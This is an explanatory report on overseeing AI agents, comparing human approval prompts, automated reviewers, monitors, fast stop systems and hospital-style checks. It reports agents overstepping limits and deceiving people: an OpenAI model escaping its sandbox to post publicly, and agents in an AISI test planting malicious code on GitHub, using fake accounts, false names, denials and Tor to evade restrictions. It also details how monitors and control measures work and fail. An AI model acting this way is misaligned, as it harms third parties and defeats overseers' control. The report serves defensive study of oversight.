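| | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
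| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Two of the three reviewers blocked legitimate actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The table can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged a different agent's actions.

One task explains much of this. A user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A reviewer can't enforce a rule it hasn't been given, so counting all of these as errors of judgement is a little harsh.

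Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a named user and project. On the same recorded actions, the miss rate fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 92% to between 20% and 26% for Codex, and from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code. (The starting figures differ a little from the table because the reviewers judged the actions again.) False alarms also fell, to 3% or less.

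The remaining misses had several causes. One was that a command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. In tests with the limits stated, a range of models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they couldn't see those results and 4% when they could. This counts against Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results from its reviewer, but the study didn't test whether attackers could exploit them. In other cases, Codex's reviewer correctly judged that the user had not authorised an action but approved it anyway, usually because the damage would be small or reversible.

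### Who reviews, and when

Anthropic's tester experiment compared people with a model at the same moment, so it shows that people are weak reviewers at that point but doesn't show that acting earlier works better. Its results are also consistent with last-moment review being an excellent safeguard if software does it.

The study by Yang and colleagues comes closer to testing the timing. When the reviewers received the stated limits only at review, they still let through 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions. The agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they received the same limits at the start. Without the limits, 13 to 54 of each product's 128 tasks ended with an out-of-scope change.

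The same information therefore helped more before the work than at the end. But the researchers wrote the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, while real users will forget things. A written limit also works only if the agent follows it, and Summer Yue's agent didn't.

### What following the whole course adds

Reviewing one action at a time misses harm that builds up over several, as in the invoice example. OpenAI found this weakness in its own systems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one of the company's research models, which could work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when the sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one task, it was told to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox and posted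 them on a public website. In another case, it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together defeated a security check.

OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The user still has to approve actions, but only rarely and when there is a specific reason for suspicion.

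When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, though OpenAI gives no percentages. OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity, but one was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

Monitoring also takes more computing power than an approval prompt. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its research models adds about 20% to the computing power they use. To limit this increase, simple detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before a person responds.

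### Why detection needs a fast stop

On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's account, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, the team missed that target by a wide margin.

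In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping such jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. The monitor sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The software briefly stores earlier permissions, which causes the delay, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate that delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers.

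An agent that acts every ten seconds takes three or four more actions if it is stopped after 35 seconds, but 900 if it is stopped after two and a half hours. Yue lost hundreds of emails partly because she didn't know a quick way to stop her agent.

However, the 35 seconds are counted from when somebody decides to stop the job. The two and a half hours in September covered both deciding and stopping, and a faster switch shortens only the stopping. OpenAI has partly dealt with this by stopping a job automatically if its monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

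Even an instant stop can't recall a password that the agent has already sent, and a delete command may finish in less than a second. Refusing the model's next request doesn't necessarily end a program that the agent has already started. Irreversible actions therefore need a reviewer or a firm limit before they run, while a monitor with a fast stop is most useful against harm that builds up over time. Control Room covers OpenAI's own research, so a company that uses agents needs its own way to cut off an agent's access.

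### Shared blind spots, false alarms and lost practice

An automated reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, especially if both use the same model, as they did in Yang and colleagues' test of Qwen Code. Using a stronger model from the same company didn't solve the problem. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with the original model and 82 with the stronger one, while Qwen Code's missed 25 of 35 and then 26. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. In a separate test, switching to the stronger model raised the number of legitimate actions Claude Code blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

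Using a reviewer from a different company might help with some errors, but probably not with most of these errors. All the models in the study improved once the researchers stated the limits, which suggests that the errors came more from missing information than from a shared way of thinking. The study didn't separately test whether a reviewer from another company catches more when it has all the facts. A model that deliberately hid its intentions would be a harder problem, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review isn't designed to protect against one.

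False alarms are less of a burden than they were with drug alerts, because the agent usually deals with them. A wrongly blocked agent tries another way, and in OpenAI's internal use it succeeded more than half the time. But companies can easily mistake false alarms for successes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless tool calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block. All of Gusto's blocks could therefore be false alarms, and someone would have to examine the blocked actions to find out.

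The worry that reviewers will get too little practice comes from Bainbridge, who argued that people lose skills they seldom use. Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. One engineer Vorwerck interviewed runs three or four sessions at once and checks in occasionally. Another goes back to approving each action by hand when the work touches live infrastructure, so he gets his practice mainly where a mistake would do the most harm.

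Answering routine prompts was probably never good practice for spotting danger, since Anthropic's testers got worse at it the more prompts they answered. When automated review replaces those prompts, the greater loss may be the user's familiarity with the work. When auto mode returns control after repeated blocks, the user takes over a session that is already in trouble and that they may not have followed for hours. A useful handover would explain what the agent was trying to do, what the reviewer blocked and why.

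## When last-moment approval does work

Suppose someone asks an agent to invite the whole family to a birthday party. The agent finds a contact list called "family" and prepares an email to 23 people, including a relative the host no longer speaks to. Sending it breaks no rule, and an automated reviewer has no reason to object because it has no information about the rift. The host, who does know, could spot the name in seconds.

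Last-moment approval also lets a person judge a fully specified action. The prompt can show the exact recipient, file and amount, whereas someone who sets a limit beforehand has to decide about a whole category without knowing which cases will arise. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every way an agent might fail, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. They add that testing long sequences of actions costs more than most organisations can afford. A person or a program therefore has to judge actions as they happen, and the person is the better choice only when they have relevant information that the software lacks.

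Finally, approval may be the last chance to stop an irreversible action. Even a poor check will sometimes catch a danger that every earlier safeguard missed, though how often varies greatly between studies.

### Why measured catch rates differ so much

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* adds some informal evidence to the three experiments described earlier. It reports on more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. The players chose to take part and knew they were looking for threats, so this was not a controlled study, but it helps to interpret the experiments.

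| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Share of requests that were harmful | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | Not reported | One planted per session | Knew they were being evaluated, but not on what |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 6 of 12 | Two practice rounds |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 7 of 18 | Judged eight example actions |
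| scalex.dev's game | About 66% | No overall figure | About 34% | Warned about threats |

In the two experiments that report refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, people refused fewer than one in ten harmless requests, so they were telling the two kinds apart.

The number of prompts probably explains little of the gap. Participants in the other two experiments made only 12 or 18 decisions, but Anthropic's testers caught about 17% even early in their sessions.

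The share of harmful requests may matter more, because people who frequently see harmful requests learn to expect them. In the game, players refused 88% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases a disk. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of commands that were also meant to be clearly dangerous. The commands and the people differed, but the game shows that many people can recognise such commands when they are looking for them.

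That alertness may fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects on tasks straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and across all tasks, programmers did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

Wording could also contribute, since Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, while Anthropic's testers had to interpret commands. But plain wording isn't always enough. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the short descriptions left out the facts that made many requests harmful.

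Even with the same interface, people caught some kinds of harm much more often than others. When Yan asked people to approve every action, 79% refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport. Between 65% and 68% refused each of the other five unwanted actions. Without the phone call, the overall catch rate would have been 68% instead of 60%. The game's players caught fewer attempts to read password files than obviously destructive commands. They did worst on `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project. Nearly two-thirds approved it, although the log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server.

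We can't tell from these studies which factor matters most, because they differ in all of them at once, as well as in participants and stakes. To find out, researchers would need to show similar people the same requests while changing one factor at a time. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary the share of harmful requests. Until such experiments are done, an organisation can only ask which study's prompts most resemble its own.

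### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

People supervising an agent can do better than they do alone. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent and could stop it if they disagreed with its actions. Letting the recording continue counted as approval.

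According to the paper's results table, people avoided the trap more often when they supervised the agent in 10 of the 16 tasks and less often in two. In the other four, everyone avoided it either way, although the paper reports that supervision made people less likely to fall for the trap in 14 tasks. Averaged over all 16 tasks, avoidance rose from 72% to 85%. The biggest gain was on the pre-ticked box, from 33% to 80%, though only about 11 people did each task in each condition.

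Part of the improvement came from the agent itself. When tested alone, Operator avoided 11 of the traps and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors avoided those five least often, at an average of 54%. This was still better than the 33% that people managed alone, so supervision seems to have helped even where the agent left the decision to the user.

Despite the improvement, participants often avoided a trap by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, without recognising the trap itself. They lost nothing by stopping in the study, but someone who needed the purchase might be more reluctant. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of responses when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Several ignored everything on the page except the product the agent had chosen. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its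 actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice.

Users almost always examined the agent's work when it explicitly asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order. This favours having the agent ask at a few well-chosen points over expecting users to watch it constantly.

### Confirmations and double-checks in hospitals

Hospitals have measured how well a prompt shown just before a clinician orders a drug or test prevents orders for the wrong patient. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a randomised trial by Adelman and colleagues with three groups. One group had to click to confirm the patient's displayed name, gender and age, another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before ordering anything, and the third had no prompt. Both prompts substantially reduced wrong-patient orders, according to ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders*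 (2012). Typing the details worked better than clicking, and cut the errors by about 41%.

The researchers counted orders that a clinician cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for another patient. This method can miss errors that nobody noticed, but it compares the groups consistently. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) later found a 35% fall over eight weeks with a similar typing prompt, though it compared only the periods before and after the change.

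This success is surprising because clinicians place more than 99.9% of orders for the correct patient, and alerts about such rare errors usually work poorly. The prompt probably works because clinicians have only one thing to check. They know whom they mean to treat, and typing the initials makes them check whose record is open. Another study, *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, covered more than 2.5 million orders and found fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed a photograph. Clinicians could compare the photograph with the person in front of them, and it didn't interrupt their work.

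A permission prompt could use the same idea. In the database example, before the agent could delete several thousand records, the developer might have to type the name of the database they meant to change. They would type the name of the test database, and the software would detect that the command targeted a different one. The prompt would have to hide the real target, or people might copy it. None of the agent experiments tested such a prompt.

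Asking a second person to check has produced much more disappointing results. Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) describes a study in which researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The nurses usually did the required second check, but rarely did it independently. Often one nurse told the other what to expect, and these checks made little difference to errors. When nurses did a second check that the rules didn't require, errors were rarer and less serious. Those nurses may have asked for help because something already worried them.

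In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, double-checking stopped none of the 29 errors it could still have stopped. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but didn't realise it was wrong.

Even when double-checking reduces errors, the reduction can be small. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 without it, or about one error prevented for every 1,160 double-checks. In the children's hospital, a double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, so at that speed preventing one error would take about 120 hours. This could be worthwhile for a drug that might kill the patient, but not for a vitamin tablet. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too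 little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors or harm.

### Conditions for keeping an approval

The approver needs information that doesn't come from the agent. The party host already knows the family, and the clinician can look at the patient. An approver who has only the agent's explanation adds little by reviewing it, much like the second nurse who has already heard the expected answer.

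The approver's competence also matters. In a randomised simulation, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), independent checks helped experienced nurses find more errors but didn't help nurses early in their careers. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar pattern among programmers. Those who rated themselves as advanced in Python fixed 57% of hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An organisation should therefore choose approvers who understand the work, even if they aren't the people who use agents most.

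Requests should usually be rare, since frequent prompts wear down attention, though the evidence is mixed. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked only high-risk drugs were more likely to report frequent errors than those that double-checked everything. The units reported their own errors, and some may have introduced checks on risky drugs because they already had problems, so this doesn't show that checking less caused the errors. The typing prompts also worked despite appearing often. Rarity seems to matter most when each request needs real thought, and less when the prompt asks for one fact the person already knows.

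Reviewing a request carefully takes time, which only high stakes justify. In the nursing trial, independent checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medications. But high stakes don't ensure that people will pay attention. In the study of compromised agents, participants considered the medical task the most serious but missed nearly all its problems.

Approvers must also be able to refuse without being penalized. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers know they may override a system, and that doing so not harm their careers where managers measure how much work people complete. An employee whose bonus depends on finished tasks has a reason to approve a doubtful one.

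A $40,000 payment to a new supplier can meet all six conditions. Such requests may come only a few times a month, and the loss could be large. A finance manager can phone the supplier on a number the agent didn't provide, and can usually wait a day before paying. The manager knows the business, and colleagues expect such checks to cause delays.

### Testing an approver

An organisation can test whether an approval works by using the fake dangerous requests suggested earlier for practice. Software would record each answer and then tell the approver it was a test. It should also record how often the approver refuses harmless requests. In the browser game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. If an automated reviewer checks actions first, the most useful test cases are dangerous actions it has missed, because a person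 could still catch them.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a test like this for companies that use agents in their own AI research. The test would involve planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and counting how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US regulators already require medical laboratories to process samples whose known results are withheld from them. The paper found that outside testers had checked AI companies' monitors in this way, but no company had published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

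Tests can also show who is good at checking what. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff worked through a simulated drug round with planted errors and hazards. They typically handled six of the eight correctly, but carried out only one of the seven steps of a proper double-check. Doctors were more likely to spot a recorded allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates.

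One drawback is that measuring an individual approver reliably takes a long time. An approver who catches 6 of 10 planted cases could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. At 30 prompts a day, with one planted case in every 200, collecting those ten results would take more than three months of working days. Planting cases more often would speed this up, but it would also make danger more common than in real work, which could make approvers more alert than usual. Pooling a whole team's results reduces the wait, though it can hide one careless approver.

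Approvers also behave differently when they suspect a test, so test results probably overstate how much real danger they catch. If managers punish misses, approvers may protect themselves by refusing too many requests.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as the right answer. Turan had three simulated reviewers, all language models with different attitudes to risk, label the same 125 agent actions. The most relaxed labeled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human approvers may also disagree, so a fair test should use requests that nearly everyone would refuse. But such a test leaves out the cases where approval is best justified, such as the unwanted party guest, because the tester doesn't know what the user knows.

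*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts such tests with simple checklists, and notes that experiments on whether oversight works require substantial expertise in studying users. A checklist is cheaper, but it can confirm that an approval step exists without showing that approvers catch dangerous requests. Smaller organisations may need their software vendor to build the tests into the product. If approvers refuse planted dangerous requests hardly more often than harmless ones, the organisation shouldn't count the approval as protection until it has changed the prompt or the approver and tested again.

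## Where to place oversight effort along an incident timeline

Having a person approve an agent's actions is only one use of oversight effort, even if the approver is well tested. The same hours could go into narrower access, clearer tasks, better monitoring or more reliable backups. These measures take effect at different points between setting up an agent and repairing the damage it does. Researchers who study injuries and industrial accidents have worked on this choice for decades, and some of their methods fit agents well.

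### The stages of an incident

William Haddon (1980), in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, divides an accident into the periods before, during and after the damaging event. For each period, he asks what people could change about the person, the machine and the surroundings. The resulting grid is called the Haddon matrix. On a factory machine, a shield over the moving parts helps before the event, an automatic shut-off limits the injury once the machine has caught a worker's hand, and an emergency release and medical care help afterwards. For car crashes, *A life course approach to injury prevention* lists good brakes before the crash and seatbelts and airbags during it.

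An agent's incident timeline needs finer divisions, because people have several separate chances to act before the damage.

| Stage | What people can still do | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Design and access | Choose the agent's tools, accounts and connections | Delete the stray password or block the connection |
| Task and plan | Change the goal, its limits or the steps | Restrict the job to the test database |
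| Work in progress | Pause, redirect or restart the agent | Stop it when the duplicates come back |
| Harmful action | Say yes or no | Refuse the delete command |
| Detection | Investigate an alert or a complaint | Notice that customers are missing |
| Containment | Stop the agent and cut off its access | Cancel the password |
| Recovery | Repair the damage and fix the cause | Restore the records from a backup |

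Safety managers in aviation draw a similar sequence as a bow-tie diagram, which Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, explains in *Introduction to BowTie*. The "top event" in the middle is the moment when people lose control of a hazard. The threats that could cause it are on the left, with the controls that prevent it. The possible consequences are on the right, with the controls that limit them. The diagram also includes escalation factors, which are conditions that weaken a control, just as alert fatigue weakens human approval.

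A bow-tie diagram has the loss of control in the middle, so anyone who draws one has to decide when that happened. In the database example, control was probably lost when the agent connected to the live system with a password it had found. Last-moment approval of the delete command then belongs on the right, beside the backups, because it limits the consequences of a failure that has already happened. Someone who put the deletion in the middle would count approval as the last preventive control and might never ask how the agent got connected.

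### Why the options narrow

During set-up, the people responsible can remove a password, supply invented records or decide that the job doesn't need an agent. During planning, they can still change the goal. By the time a permission prompt appears, the agent has chosen its method, and the approver can usually only accept or reject it. A refusal leaves the agent's goal and access unchanged and normally applies to one command, while an early change applies to every later run.

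As an incident unfolds, people learn more but have fewer options, which is why they miss early opportunities to act, as they did with the forgotten password. It makes sense to act as soon as someone knows enough to choose correctly. For a spending limit, that may be during set-up, but for a party invitation, it may be just before the agent sends it.

Controls that take effect late can also work very well. Haddon compares closing swimming pools with vaccination as ways of preventing polio. Closing pools keeps children away from the virus only while they stay away from water. Vaccination takes effect later in the chain of causes but works better, because nobody has to keep changing their behaviour. Haddon calls measures "active" if they require a lot of action from individuals and "passive" if they require none, and he gives proven passive measures much higher priority.

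Last-moment approval is an active control, but an automatic backup that the agent can't reach is passive, even though people use it last. So the sixth premise, that earlier controls do more, needs some adjustment, because a late control can share the main advantage of an early one if someone prepares it beforehand.

### Where developers put their effort

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) identifies four forms of oversight from interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work. Control beforehand, joint planning with the agent, and live monitoring match the first three stages of the timeline. The fourth form is review after the agent has finished.

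Some developers spent a lot of time on controlling the agent before it started work, including one who kept a list of things it must never delete. Others accepted the default settings. Many felt they had little control over how the agent worked, partly because they relied mostly on how they worded each request. They also drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces they could test separately.

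They rarely monitored agents live. Those who did step in found it hard to correct an agent mid-task. One said that new instructions didn't correct it, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Even before an agent did anything harmful, the only practical options could be to stop it or let it continue.

Developers talked most about later review, in which they read the agent's changes or ran tests. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. When the agent fixed a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. This review can still prevent harm from a bug if the code has not yet reached customers, but it comes too late to save a file that the agent deleted while writing the code.

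None of the four forms consists of approving single actions, but this may partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when most participants gave agents fairly small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this explains the lack of live monitoring. If people watch today's longer-running agents just as rarely, a mistake has more time to spread.

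### Checking during a task or at the end

An agent can also stop for review partway through a task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first observed eight people using agents that ran from start to finish without asking for confirmation. When the result was wrong, participants usually searched the record for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that point.

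The researchers built a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected total time. For each possible checkpoint, it adds the time a person needs to confirm the work to the expected time lost to errors. It calculates that loss by multiplying the chance that the first error occurred at each step by the time needed to find the error and redo the work done since.

Suppose an agent edits an image in 12 ten-second steps and makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only three, which takes 30 seconds. But if the mistake is in the last step, the earlier check only wastes time. The best schedule therefore depends on the agent's accuracy, and a more accurate agent would need fewer checks. At 91% accuracy per step, the figure the researchers used for image editing,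 an agent gets all 12 steps right only about 32% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person tried both methods on each task, and six of their seven trials contained an error. Checks during the task reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. The time fell by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late.

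This study measured efficiency, not safety. Time was the only penalty in the model, and participants could fix every error by having the agent repeat the work. Most of them agreed that checks during a task help prevent harmful errors, but no error in the study could do lasting harm. The model also assumes that a person who confirms a step has judged it correctly, but people asked to approve dangerous commands often misjudge them.

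A schedule designed for safety could need checks near the end of a task, where they saved no time in the experiment, because agents often pay, send or publish at that stage. If the action is irreversible, a check has to come immediately before it, even if that slows the task. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

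### The AI Security Institute's incident, stage by stage

In July 2026, agents began targeting real people during a test conducted by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents' task was to solve a security challenge on a simulated computer network. The incident involved all seven stages of the timeline.

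**Design and access.** AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. That boundary held, but no agent tried to break through it. Willison's (2026) blog post on the case, *Incident Report*, calls the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the missing filters.

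**Task and plan.** In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* points out that the agents also had no explicit instructions about what they must not do online. Correct instructions might have prevented some of the trouble but probably not all of it, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

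**Work in progress.** Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of that model's 43 runs, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation live. A problem in one run spread to others because an agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

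**The harmful action.** In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, apparently because it mistook the project for part of the test. Willison writes that it created a second account to endorse the change and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. When another GitHub user identified the code as malicious, the agent denied it and replaced the code with a new malicious version, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A maintainer rejected the change.

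The maintainer's refusal was a last-moment human decision, and it held even though the agent was actively trying to deceive them. The maintainer could inspect the code and knew the project, and a third party had publicly warned about the change. A developer answering routine permission prompts rarely has that kind of help. The refusal protected the project but left the agent with internet access. The maintainer also had no part in the test, so the refusal wasn't one of AISI's own safeguards. Someone else opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment, but the isolation limited what it could reach. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

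**Detection.** On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. If it hadn't needed to, AISI might have discovered the activity even later.

**Containment.** Staff began reviewing the activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. But the agents had already been taking unsanctioned actions for more than two days. An alert on the first day would have shortened the incident by more than two days, compared with at most an hour for an instant stop after the actual alert.

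**Recovery.** AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

Most of the changes AISI announced apply to the early stages. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. The institute is building finer network controls. These matter because many tools are on GitHub, and an agent allowed to access the whole site could still post there. AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved as intended, and live monitoring that can block actions outside the task.

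None of these changes adds human approval of individual actions, even though a maintainer's refusal stopped the worst action. AISI was probably right not to add it. The maintainer was judging a proposed change to a project they knew, whereas a person approving every action in 122 long runs would face so many prompts that they would wear down.

### How much each control contributes

A simple calculation helps to compare approval with controls at other stages. Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful actions, and approvers stop 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did. Halving the agent's access makes half of the harmful actions impossible, and backups allow people to fully repair 80% of the damage from those that remain. Those last two figures are invented, and the calculation also assumes that each control works equally well on whatever the others let through. The number of lasting harms is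 then

100 × 0.864 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8.64.

| Controls in place | Harms left |
|---|---|
| Approval alone | 86.4 |
| Approval and halved access | 43.2 |
| Approval, halved access and backups | 8.6 |
| Halved access and backups, without approval | 10.0 |

Removing only approval from the full set of controls raises the number of lasting harms from 8.6 to 10. Removing only the access limit raises it to 17.3, and removing only the backups raises it to 43.2. Approval prevents few lasting harms here because approvers catch few of the harmful actions, not because it comes late. If they caught 59.6% of them, as approvers did in Yan's experiment, only about four would cause lasting harm.

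The calculation treats all harms as equal and ignores the damage done before recovery. A company that restores its database may still have been unable to serve customers for a day. The 80% figure also couldn't apply to a leaked password or a published secret.

Controls that share a weakness prevent less harm than the multiplication suggests. Suppose 50 of the 100 harmful actions get past the access limit, and in 20 of those cases the same overly powerful account that let the action through can also delete the backups. All 20 do lasting harm, as do six of the other 30, for a total of 26 instead of 10. Adding approval reduces the total only to about 22.5.

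Approvers can also miss the same dangerous actions that earlier controls miss. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that its automated reviewer missed. If approvers caught the same share of the harmful actions that the access limit let through, they would reduce the ten lasting harms only to 9.5.

### What chemical plants assume about human response

Chemical engineers make similar calculations in layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often a dangerous fault will occur, then multiply by the probability that each layer will fail when needed. If a fault occurs once every ten years and the only layer fails one time in ten, an accident should happen about once a century. A layer counts only if it is independent of the original fault and of the other layers.

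Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, limits how reliable engineers can assume a human response to be. In a well-designed system, they typically assume that an operator will fail to act correctly one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may claim one failure in 100, but no better. Anthropic's testers failed about 86 times in 100, so assuming the typical one-in-ten failure rate for an ordinary permission prompt would overstate its catch rate more than sixfold.

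*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) accepts the typical credit for an operator's response without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act. The operator must also have explicit criteria and instructions, not need to coordinate an emergency response with other people, and be able to see whether the action is working. Otherwise, the plant has to justify the figure by calculation or with its own data. Many permission prompts would fail this screening because approvers have no written criteria for refusing.

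Bridges and colleagues also give no credit to an operator whose own mistake started the problem, because the cause of the mistake, such as fatigue or lack of knowledge, may still be present. Under this rule, many approvals of agent actions would get no credit, because the developer who answers an agent's approval prompts is often the person who gave it too much access or described the task too vaguely.

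HSE (2016) also denies plants the credit if the operator relies on the same sensor as another protective layer or has other demands on their time. An approver who knows only what the agent reports has a similar problem with shared information, and most approvers are doing other work.

The equipment that alerts the operator can also fail. In the examples from *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, the hardware alone had a failure probability of 0.045 or 0.024, depending on its quality, so even a perfect operator could not have brought the total failure probability down to 0.01. Permission prompts have the same limitation if the agent decides when to ask. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, so even a perfect approver could not have refused the other 9%.

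Even these cautious industrial rules may be too lenient for agents, because an agent, unlike a stuck valve, can look for another way to cause harm after it is blocked. AISI's most troublesome agent kept trying new methods for more than a day. A control that stops each harmful attempt 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of stopping ten independent attempts in a row.

### A rule for allocating effort

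Organisations can decide where to put oversight effort by considering the worst harm an agent could do with its access. The most important factors are whether people can reverse that harm, how severe it would be, and how quickly it would become permanent.

If people can reverse the harm, oversight effort should go mainly into tested backups and review after the work. If they can't and the harm would be severe, the agent should not have the access that makes it possible unless the task requires it. In that case, software should limit the access as tightly as possible, and a person should approve the action if they know something relevant that the software doesn't. Minor harms rarely justify an interruption, even if they are irreversible.

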